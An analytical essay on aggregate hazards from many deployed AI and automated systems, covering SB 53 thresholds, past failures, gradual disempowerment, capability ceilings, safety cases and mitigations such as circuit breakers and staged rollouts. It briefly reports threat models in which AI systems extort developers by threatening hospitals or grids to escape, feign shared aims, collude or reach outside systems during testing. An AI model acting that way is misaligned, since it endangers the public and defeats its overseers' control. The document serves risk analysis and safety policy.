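Some of these failures have already caused enough deaths or financial losses to pass the thresholds for catastrophic risk in California's main AI safety law, though none meets the law's full definition. None has done lasting damage to humanity as a whole. There are three well-known arguments that many interacting systems could cause far greater harm, and the one about automated weapons depends least on skilled AI.

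### What counts as a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to assess catastrophic risks. In the text given by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

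- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law covers only "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

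Existential risk is a much stricter standard than catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines it as the possibility of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A war that killed millions would not meet this standard if humanity later recovered.

The table compares the earlier cases for which someone has published a figure for losses or people affected.

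| Case | Deaths | Lasting money loss | People affected | Time to stop | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | None | Small, no total | Investors who sold near the bottom | 13 minutes for futures, longer for some shares | Prices recovered, and exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | None | $460 million | Mainly one firm | 45 minutes | Very little |
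| MiDAS, 2013–15 | No count | No total; $20 million settlement | About 44,000 falsely accused | About two years | Some of the money |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Many linked to it, no total | A$751 million taken, later repaid | About 433,000 | Over four years | The debts, but not the deaths |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | Over $18 billion for Boeing | Passengers, crews and their families | 135 days after the first crash | The design, but not the deaths |
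| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None confirmed | $5.4 billion for large American firms | Users of 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes, then days of repairs | Nearly all the computers, but not the lost business |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | At least 7 | €1.6 billion | Mainland Spain and Portugal | Nobody stopped it; collapse took 27 seconds | Power supply, within 16 hours |
| Amazon, 2025 | None confirmed | $38–581 million insured | Over 17 million outage reports | 2.5 hours, with effects for about 14 | The service |
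| US air traffic, 2026 | None | No total | Over 1.5 million passengers | Under 5 hours | The service, but not the missed journeys |

Each of the two 737 MAX crashes passes the 50-death threshold. The CrowdStrike outage and the Iberian blackout pass $1 billion if lost business counts as lost property. Whether it does is uncertain, because the law describes property only as "tangible or intangible". The other cases fall short of both thresholds on the available figures.

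All nine fall outside the legal definition because none involved a frontier model. Most would fall outside it even if one had been involved. If a frontier model had written CrowdStrike's faulty rule, the outage would still not have qualified, because writing a bad update is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition covers. The definition may also exclude repeated small harms. A model that cheated ten million people out of $200 each would take $2 billion, but a court might treat this as ten million separate incidents. The legislators accepted that less advanced models might also pose catastrophic risks in future, and that California might then need another law.

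The table leaves out the two largest harms in the earlier cases because nobody knows how much automation contributed to them. These are the violence against the Rohingya and the almost $21 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime in 2025. The violence would pass any of these numerical thresholds, but nobody has measured how much of it was due to Facebook's ranking.

### The case that societies recover

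Sceptics can point out that most of these systems recovered quickly. Most American share prices were close to their earlier level 36 minutes after the fund company began its sale in 2010. Spain had power again by the next morning. Some 3,500 aircraft landed safely during the 2026 air traffic failure. The losses were also small relative to the economies that bore them. The $5.4 billion lost in the CrowdStrike failure was about 0.02 per cent of a year's American output, so a loss of 1 per cent would be more than 50 times as large.

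Accidents also lead to better rules and designs. Financial regulators responded to flash crashes with circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too fast, and Boeing redesigned the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes. But people often fix only the fault that just harmed them, as Knight Capital did the year before its $460 million loss.

Recovery in these cases usually depended on the harm being reversible and on someone having the power to halt the systems. An exchange can cancel a trade because it controls the record, but no regulator could reverse an air crash. Spain's grid restarted within hours partly because relays had protected the power plants from damage. CrowdStrike could withdraw its own update, and the aviation authority could stop every departure in the country. The good record of recovery is therefore fair evidence about systems of this kind, but little evidence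 about systems that do irreversible damage or that no common authority controls.

### Flash war

In Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security warned of a "flash war", in which automated weapons on two sides react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can control it. Opposing armies have no common authority that could halt both sides' weapons.

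Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) explains why states might build such weapons even if none wants this outcome. He denies that there is an AI arms race in the usual sense, since AI research took up only about 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget in 2020. But a state that automates its forces can react faster, which puts pressure on its rivals to automate too, until all of them have less control and none has gained an advantage.

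A simple cascade shows why speed matters. Suppose each side's system responds to an attack after ten seconds with 1.5 times the force it received. If the first attack is one missile, the tenth reply comes 100 seconds later with about 58. If officers had to approve each reply and took ten minutes each time, the same escalation would take 100 minutes, which might be long enough for the two governments to talk. If each reply used only 0.9 times the force, the exchange would shrink until it stopped.

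A pause between armies, like the one in E-Mini trading in 2010, would require the states involved to agree to it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that trading programs work within a structured market, while military systems face opponents in far less predictable conditions.

Competition may also lead armed forces to test their systems too little. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to stay on schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow pattern. In April 2000 that pattern caused a crash that killed 19 people.

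The argument is still largely speculative, because no war has yet escalated in this way. Missiles take time to reach their targets, and stocks run out. Scharre himself notes that armed forces need machine speed in only a few areas today, such as defending ships and bases against incoming missiles, and that they have strong reasons to want reliable equipment. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that people have hoped for and feared autonomous weapons for over 50 years. The dangers it describes are unmanageable administrative complexity and the suffering caused by long, limited conflicts.

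A flash war would not require skilled AI, since a program can return fire by following a single rule. How much harm the program does depends mainly on what it is authorized to do. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, recounts that in 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the Soviet Union had connected that system directly to its missiles, a crude program could have started a nuclear war. Automated retaliation is the clearest way weak systems could do lasting damage to humanity, and keeping people in charge of nuclear launches would block its most direct form.

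### Accumulated damage

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also destroy a civilisation slowly. In what she calls "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She distinguishes this from "decisive" risk, a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals regularly break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people no longer trust the authorities trying to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate,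 and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Each of these steps is conceivable, but the conclusion depends on society losing strength faster than it can repair itself. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of 100 units. If new disruptions remove 5 units of that capacity each year and repairs restore 4, then after about 30 years the country could no longer survive a shock of 70 units. If repairs restore 5 units, its capacity stays at 100. Nobody has measured either rate for a real society. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations and for monitoring that could detect an approaching threshold, but does not estimate where the threshold lies.

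She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people notice when life deteriorates, and they organise, protest and change governments. This is a fair criticism of the scenario but a little unfair to the theory behind it, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and expects society's ability to correct itself to decline only gradually. Jedlička does not think that public reaction makes the future safe, because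 fear of AI could itself cause a sudden break, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank.

The accumulative argument does not require superintelligent AI, but its 2040 story includes some very capable systems. Laboratories with little expertise use AI to engineer deadlier pathogens, and networks of AI agents attack national infrastructure. A limit on AI capability might prevent both. A version with only weak systems would have to rely on harms such as surveillance, false debts and market crashes, followed by a shock from another source, such as a war. The argument allows this, but the weaker the systems are, the more of the harm has to come from other sources. In line with this, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the competence of the AI involved in gradual loss of control as "variable".

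### Gradual disempowerment

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a slow loss of human control. Companies and governments now have to take some account of ordinary people because they depend on people's work, taxes and support. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, they would depend on people less. As Jedlička summarises the argument, people would lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, AI would produce much of the culture, and a state run largely by AI could work efficiently without democratic participation. Each loss would make the others harder to resist, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

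People could be permanently disempowered while staying numerous and prosperous, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for this outcome. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic way of getting it back. Unemployment or dependence on AI would not be enough.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not do what people want, or leave a small group of people in power. In his view, wages might disappear, but people would still receive income from the companies and machines they own, and would still choose which culture to buy. Political leaders with honest and capable AI advisers would see that they were losing control and would have strong reasons to cooperate to stop it. He guesses that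 everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks a slow process would leave time to respond.

Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. Ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and people who live entirely on investments cannot return to work if they lose them. Culture also shapes what buyers want. Davidson's tenfold figure is a guess from notes he calls very rough. His criticism is more convincing about who would lose power than about whether most people would, since concentrated power would still leave the majority with little influence.

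This argument requires more capable AI than the other two. Kulveit and his co-authors assume that AI systems will become better than human experts in many fields, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that disempowerment will take only a few years as AI approaches superhuman ability. A limit that kept every model well below human experts would prevent most of this disempowerment.

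A milder version could begin with today's assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with people who use AI. If the AI users get more done but their work reflects human values less faithfully, competition will spread that kind of work anyway. Governments can also give a very simple program power over people, as Australia did with Robodebt. But the people it accused did not lose their influence permanently, because lawyers and courts could still challenge the scheme.

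## What does a ceiling on each model's capability say about aggregate hazards?

A capability ceiling is good evidence against deliberate harms that need rare skill, such as building a biological weapon, but weak evidence against aggregate hazards. The argument from a ceiling to safety has two premises:

1. Every route to a catastrophe includes a step that requires skill above a certain level.
2. No deployed model has that much skill.

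If a model needs certain capabilities to cause a catastrophe, and no deployed model has them, then no deployed model can cause one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models, contains a version of this argument. The company looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and sets each threshold at "the minimal set of capabilities" the model would need. If a model reaches no threshold, the company considers its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

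The first premise is false as a general claim. MCAS, the program that contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes, had very little capability, and a program for automatic nuclear retaliation would need even less. When harm requires only that systems be numerous, similar, tightly coupled or given wide authority, there may be no difficult step at which a weak system would fail. The premise is plausible for biological weapons, because few people have the expertise to design and produce one, and a model that lacks this expertise can't supply it.

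A capability threshold for such harms would be too low to help anyone decide which systems need more care. If a million water heaters overload the grid by switching on at 1 a.m., the minimal capability is switching on at that time, which every timer on sale can do. A company that relies on capability thresholds therefore has a good reason to leave these hazards out, but it then can't treat a model's low scores as evidence about them.

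The second premise also has a gap, because it concerns one model at a time, and many copies can sometimes solve problems that one copy almost never solves.

### A refund assistant

Suppose a retailer's AI assistant has no dangerous skills, but it is allowed to approve refunds of up to $50 and handles 2 million requests a day. A faulty update makes it approve every request. The retailer loses at most $100 million a day, or $25 million if staff halt the assistant after six hours. The real loss would be smaller, because many customers ask for less than $50 and some are owed the money anyway.

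The table shows how the maximum loss changes with skill, authority and time to stop.

| Assistant | Refund limit | Time to stop | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $50 | 6 hours | $25 million |
| More skilled, same fault | $50 | 6 hours | $25 million |
| More skilled, trusted with more | $500 | 6 hours | $250 million |
| Original | $10 | 6 hours | $5 million |
| Original | $50 | 15 minutes | About $1 million |
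| Original | $10 | 15 minutes | About $200,000 |

An assistant's skill matters more on ordinary days than on the day of the faulty update. If the original assistant wrongly approves 2 per cent of requests, it makes 40,000 mistakes a day, which cost up to $2 million. If a better assistant wrongly approves 0.5 per cent, its mistakes cost up to $500,000 a day. On the day of the faulty update, both approve everything, though a very skilled assistant might notice that it was approving far more refunds than usual and alert someone, who could then stop the approvals sooner.

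Reducing the systems' authority creates more work for staff. If half of the requests are for more than $10, a $10 limit leaves staff with a million decisions a day. At two minutes each, they would occupy about 4,200 people working eight-hour shifts.

These maximums also assume that customers don't react. If news of the fault spread online and requests doubled every hour, customers would make 5.25 million requests in six hours instead of 500,000, and the retailer could lose more than $260 million.

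If ten retailers of this size used the same assistant, and its supplier sent the faulty update to all of them at once, they could together lose $1 billion a day, even though the assistant would be no more skilled than if only one retailer used it. That amount matches the property-loss threshold in California's SB 53, but the law's definition of a catastrophic risk would exclude this fault, as it would have excluded CrowdStrike's.

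### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer would argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe. A red team, thinking like an attacker, lists strategies that a user or the model itself could pursue if nothing restrained the model. It then designs safe "proxy tasks" that any system capable of the real strategy should be able to do. For a biological weapon, the proxy might be answering more than half of a set of relevant questions correctly. The developer trains the model on examples of people doing the tasks. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it couldn't carry out the strategy either.

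This conclusion also assumes that the training is good enough to bring out any hidden skill and that the model does not gain the skill after release. The red team must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the model's users will be, which is hard to establish because users may connect the model to other software in ways the team never tried. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task.

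They think the argument can be very strong when this margin is large, but expect it to stop working as models improve. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous skills on the list.

A red team lists strategies, or things that someone tries to do. For the refund assistant, the team might list customers tricking the assistant into paying them twice. It would have no reason to list the faulty update, because that isn't something anyone is trying to do, and there is no proxy task for the assistant to fail.

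### The six-step safety case

A full safety case, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, has six steps:

1. Define everything the developer wants to deploy, and the setting.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the model.
4. Divide the whole into small subsystems, such as one AI agent and a program that monitors its outputs.
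5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Assess the risk that subsystems do so by interacting.

Cascades fit naturally in the sixth step. Repetition doesn't fit well in either of the last two steps. For example, when a billing program overcharges ten million customers by two dollars each, no single copy causes an unacceptable outcome, and the copies don't interact.

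The sixth step is also the hardest to carry out. Clymer and colleagues admit that standard capability evaluations "may become impractical" for thousands of systems. To learn whether a thousand AI systems could take over a company, for example, testers might have to train all of them to coordinate against a mock company. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing groups of increasing size and monitoring the messages between systems, since a coordinated attack would require many illicit ones. Such monitoring would miss the refund assistant's failure, because its copies would all approve bad requests without exchanging messages.

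Most of their group scenarios assume that AI systems misbehave. In one, called "Strike", systems that run hospitals or power grids threaten to shut them down unless the developer helps the systems escape. The causes they list for large-scale misbehaviour include systems that only pretend to share people's aims, and harmful instructions that spread from one system to another. Faulty updates and misread sensors are a different kind of cause, and have been much more common in the cases so far.

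The framework could cover ordinary faults without much change. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as caused by the deployed systems if it would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement, and that definition includes accidents. Two of their defences against instructions that spread between systems, giving systems different vulnerabilities and isolating those that start to behave badly, would also help against some faults. They also want independent experts to write a "risk case", which argues that the systems are dangerous, so that regulators can compare it with the developer's safety case. The risk case could include the possibility of a faulty update.

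Each safety case covers what one developer deploys, so even a thorough case could miss a feedback loop that runs through many firms' programs, like the one in the flash crash.

### What the companies' frameworks measure

Capability thresholds are now standard in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, finds them in the policies of twelve developers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that such policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

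Google DeepMind considers the scope of a deployment when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough for a model that has reached a misuse threshold. For a model below every threshold, its rule for accepting risk does not depend on how many people will use the model. The company tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that users are likely to add, which should reveal some of the capability models gain from repeated attempts. It also limits the framework to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities" and leaves other risks to its other safety practices.

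OpenAI used to rely on a ceiling on its models' capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the "models' own limitations" had until then given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. The company tracks a capability closely only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Aggregate hazards tend to fail several of these criteria:

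- Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The refund fault would have to continue for 1,000 days to cost even $100 billion.
- A measurable risk is one that capability tests can closely track, and no test of a single model can track a harm that depends on how many copies people run.
- A net new outcome is one that people couldn't have brought about with the tools of about 2021. Simple programs had already caused market crashes and mass false debts by then.

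These are sensible criteria for deciding which skills to test, but they steer attention away from hazards that don't depend on skill.

OpenAI has since become more cautious about calling test results ceilings. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time capability test as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. The company also thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand as a defence against many kinds of manipulation, such as influence operations. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing.

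By November, OpenAI was judging its safeguards against both a model's capabilities and its access, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Access is close in meaning to "authority" in this discussion. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests involve groups, but the models are skilled and trying to escape, so the tests would not show what happens when many copies of a model make the same ordinary mistake.

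Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to setting a threshold based on authority. One of its "capability or usage" thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. But the systems must also have a moderate capacity for acting independently and for subterfuge, so a refund assistant with access to a large budget would not qualify. For systems that only just reach this threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer's argument for safety might "rely heavily on capability limitations".

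Anthropic's own argument includes much more than a ceiling on capability. According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and adds claims about how the models behave and how well the company could limit any harm. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* also states that the overall risk depends on many developers, in the sense that a careful company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on. This is a different problem from many individually harmless systems combining to cause harm.

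### Could a ceiling tell us nothing at all?

The refund example might suggest that a ceiling on each model's capability is irrelevant to aggregate hazards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and co-authors, gives this view some support. They point out that other surveys of AI risk focus mainly on individual systems, whereas theirs examines what can go wrong between systems. They divide these failures into miscoordination (agents with compatible goals failing to work together), conflict and collusion. One of their case studies concerns pricing algorithms that colluded in the German petrol market.

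Hammond and co-authors also list seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Network effects depend on how agents are connected, so testers can't measure them by examining one agent. In emergent agency, a group acts as though it had goals or abilities of its own, so a limit tested on one model may not hold for the group.

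The survey is about advanced agents, so it does not show that skill is irrelevant. Some market-wide harms require skill, such as the planned price manipulation by AI speculators, and a ceiling on each model's capability also limits what a group can achieve by pooling attempts. We can infer almost nothing from a ceiling about the hazard of a faulty update sent to identical systems, but we can infer something about some other aggregate hazards.

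### Are weak systems easier to control?

A better argument for capability ceilings is that weak systems don't hide their faults or resist being halted, which should make them quicker to stop and their test results easier to trust. Highly capable systems are harder to contain. OpenAI concluded from the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face that it should not rely on isolation alone.

This is an advantage, but most of the delays described so far didn't involve concealment by the system. Knight Capital's staff saw the problem early but couldn't find its source, and Australian officials kept Robodebt running despite warnings.

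Operators may also hesitate to halt a system that many people need. Clymer and colleagues imagine AI systems exploiting this dependence in their "Strike" scenario, but dependence could delay a shutdown even if no system makes a threat. If a hospital uses a simple program to schedule every surgery, its managers may leave the program running while they look for the fault.

A second advantage of weak systems is that people may trust them with less. A retailer that knows its assistant is unreliable might limit refunds to $5. However, weak models are often cheap, and people are likely to deploy cheap models most widely. Suppose a weak model costs a tenth as much per request as a strong one, so its owner uses it for ten times as many requests, and it makes three times as many mistakes per request. It then makes 30 times as many mistakes in total. To keep the total cost of mistakes from rising,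 the owner would have to cut the average cost of a mistake to a thirtieth, for example by lowering a $50 refund limit to $1.67.

Owners sometimes give simple programs a lot of authority, as the Robodebt case shows. People may trust simple programs more than complicated ones because a fixed rule looks predictable and usually is predictable in a single case.

Greater skill can also reduce the danger, as it did for the language-model investors in the fund experiment. In other situations it increases the danger, because more capable language models tend to make more similar mistakes and owners are likely to give a capable system more work and authority. A rule that kept every model weak would therefore remove some aggregate hazards but might increase others, for example by encouraging a firm to replace one capable system with a thousand cheap ones.

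Weak systems are easier to control, other things being equal. If two refund assistants have the same limit, workload and operators, the one that can't deceive anyone is safer to halt. In practice, a change in an assistant's skill usually changes its workload and limit too.

### Is this the deployer's problem?

Another reply is that aggregate hazards don't belong in a model's safety case. The retailer decides how much its assistant may refund and who watches the totals. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know how many companies will use it, or for what, and a safety case that tried to cover every use would be mostly guesswork. Existing law often holds the company using a system responsible. The market-access rule that Knight Capital broke, for example, applies to brokers. A banking or aviation regulator also knows far more than an AI company about what can go wrong in its industry.

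I find this convincing for a fault whose effects stay within one company, but less so when many companies share a model. Each of the ten retailers in the example can see a possible loss of $100 million a day, but only the supplier knows that all ten will receive the same update, and only the supplier can send it to one of them first. Sector regulators also see only part of the risk, because the same model may approve payments at a bank and answer patients at a hospital. The supplier may not know how much authority its customers have given the assistant.

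The third step of Clymer and colleagues' safety case could combine these two kinds of knowledge. In that step, developers already have to justify assumptions about the setting, such as that companies allowed to retrain the model will follow the terms of service. A developer could add an assumption about authority, for example that no customer lets the assistant pay out more than $5 million a day in total. The developer would have to reassess the risk if a customer wanted a higher limit. Lawmakers could also base duties on a service's reach instead of its capability.

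This reply also limits what regulators can conclude from capability tests. If aggregate hazards are outside a model's safety case, a bank regulator can't treat that safety case as evidence that the model is safe to connect to every bank.

### The claim that a ceiling can support

A developer with thorough tests and a large margin of safety could reasonably make the narrower claim that the model, alone or in groups, can't supply the skill required for any harm on a stated list when given the tools and number of attempts that testers allowed. The claim would hold only until someone substantially changed the model or found a better way to use it.

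For a refund assistant, the developer could also argue that the model is too weak to hide a fault or resist a shutdown. That would rule out one reason a shutdown might take a long time. But showing that a faulty update could cost no more than $1 million would still require evidence that the refund limit works, that the number of requests can't surge, and that staff can halt every copy within 15 minutes.

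## What limits aggregate hazards if capability ceilings do not?

Firms and regulators can limit aggregate hazards directly, by capping how much automated systems do, slowing the spread of faults and making systems easier to halt. Most of these limits work without anyone having to list the possible hazards. A spending cap applies whether a bug, a thief or a bad update causes the overspending, whereas a capability test covers only the harms its designers thought of. But every limit has drawbacks, and some have worsened the disorder they were meant to contain.

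| Limit | What it acts on | Does it need a list of hazards? |
|---|---|---|
| Order and spending limits | Authority and rate of harm | No, but someone must choose the amount |
| Price bands and trading halts | Speed of a cascade | No, but some number must visibly go wrong |
| Staged rollouts and isolation | Number of systems a fault reaches | No |
| Different models or suppliers | Correlation between failures | No |
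| Kill switches | Time to stop | No, but someone must notice the harm |
| Legal duties to assess risk | What companies look for | Usually |

### Limits on orders and spending

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. The broker's system must reject an order before it is sent if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is far outside the normal range, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year. Some brokers had previously let fast-trading customers send orders without any checks.

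Knight Capital broke this rule in 2012. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a program that enforced the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

Limits that block an order work much better than limits that only warn someone. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's system blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up list of warnings about the rest, and a program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before he cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

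Limits on each firm do not limit the whole market. If 500 firms may each sell $50 million of shares in a minute, together they may sell $25 billion. The fund company placed its 2010 sell order intentionally, so there was no mistake for an error check to catch.

The same method works outside finance. A retailer can cap the total that all copies of its refund assistant pay out in an hour. A limit on each refund would not stop a fault that approves a million small ones. A cap set too low would stop valid refunds on the busiest day of the year, and managers who expect this may set it too high to be of much use.

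### Price bands and trading halts

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity once a set limit is crossed. Since 2013, American exchanges have prevented trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is usually 5 per cent on either side, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

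The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes and prices did not fall to the second limit. This is encouraging, though nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

The halts on individual shares worked badly on 24 August 2015. American share prices dropped sharply at the opening, after heavy falls in China. The SEC's staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds that day. The worst-affected funds fell much further than the shares they held. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 fell by as much as 26 per cent, while the index never fell by much more than 5 per cent.

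Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they need current prices for the fund and the shares to do so. That morning many shares opened late or were halted, so arbitrageurs could not tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss, and many stopped buying. The fund's price then fell until it also reached a limit, which left traders with one less price they could use to value other assets.

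Halts also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund holds shares worth $95 but reopens at $70 because few buyers have arrived. With a 10 per cent band, which applied to large companies and many funds just after the market opened, the price can rise only to $77 before another halt. If each reopening starts at the price that triggered the halt, the price needs three more halts, or 15 minutes, to reach $95. The halts helped to separate prices that normally move together, although they did not start the fall. Exchanges later changed the way they reopen halted shares to give buyers more time to arrive.

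A trading halt can also encourage selling before it begins, because investors who expect to be locked in have good reason to sell first. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on the rule's first trading day and again three days later, the second time in less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, shows in a mathematical model that the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile near the limit and more likely to reach it.

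Circuit breakers seem to work best when they halt linked markets together and are set far enough below the current price to leave traders room to trade. They also depend on a number, such as a share price, that changes quickly and visibly when something is wrong. Robodebt had no such number, because the debts it raised looked like money the government was owed.

### Staged rollouts, rollback and isolation

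In a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a small share of its systems and watches them for a while before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rule to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and then stopped, only about 85,000 would have needed repair. The company later introduced staged releases for such rules.

The first stage reveals only faults that appear quickly and often. Suppose it covers 1,000 computers for one day. If a fault crashes one computer in 100 each day, the company is almost certain to see it. If a fault crashes one in 100,000, the chance of seeing it is 1 per cent, yet on ten million computers it would cause about 100 crashes a day. A fault that depends on a date or an unusual workload may not appear in any stage.

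Companies also tend to release new code in stages but not new data. In May 2025 Google introduced a change to its cloud service one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. On 12 June such a policy arrived with blank fields. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and the code crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and bypassed the faulty code everywhere within 40. Recovery in one large region took nearly three hours because so many servers restarted together that they overloaded a database they all needed.

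Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measure such as the crash rate rises too far. This stops failures sooner, but only those that affect the measure. A refund assistant that begins to approve every request may look better than before, since it answers quickly and customers rarely complain. Rollback also cannot recover money already paid out, or repair a computer that crashes before it can download the old version.

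Slow rollouts also conflict with the pressure to patch quickly, so a company might release an urgent security patch in hours and a new feature over several weeks.

Isolation limits how far a fault spreads. Colm MacCárthaigh, an Amazon engineer, describes one method in *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*. Suppose eight servers handle many customers, and one customer sends a request that crashes every server it reaches. If customers share all eight servers, everyone loses service. If the company divides the servers into four fixed pairs, a quarter of customers lose service.

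The company can instead assign each customer a random pair of servers. There are 28 possible pairs, so only one customer in 28 loses both servers. Another 12 in 28 lose one, and the remaining 15 lose neither. This protection works regardless of why the request crashed the servers. It fails if the servers all rely on the same component, or if the barriers between them have a fault, as in Microsoft's November 2026 outage. Separate groups also have fewer neighbours to absorb a shock, as in the example of the ten banks.

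### Different models and suppliers

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes commission several versions from separate teams and combine their outputs by vote. This is very effective if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple missile-defence problem from the same specification, then ran every program on a million random inputs.

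The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the number expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some students had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

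In their published counts, a single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million. If three randomly chosen programs took a majority vote, at least two of them would be wrong on about 37. Voting would have reduced failures by a factor of about 19, but if the programs had failed independently, it would have reduced them to about one in a million. Supporters of the method objected that professional teams under stricter rules would do better. The experiment is still strong evidence against assuming that programs fail independently just because their programmers never spoke to one another.

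AI models from different companies also share many mistakes, and in Kohli's simulated market, dividing clients among ten providers made no detectable difference to the worst market-wide falls. Using separate suppliers helps more when the fault is confined to one of them. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November 2026 the Bank argued that financial firms should not rely on a single provider of critical software, citing recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services.

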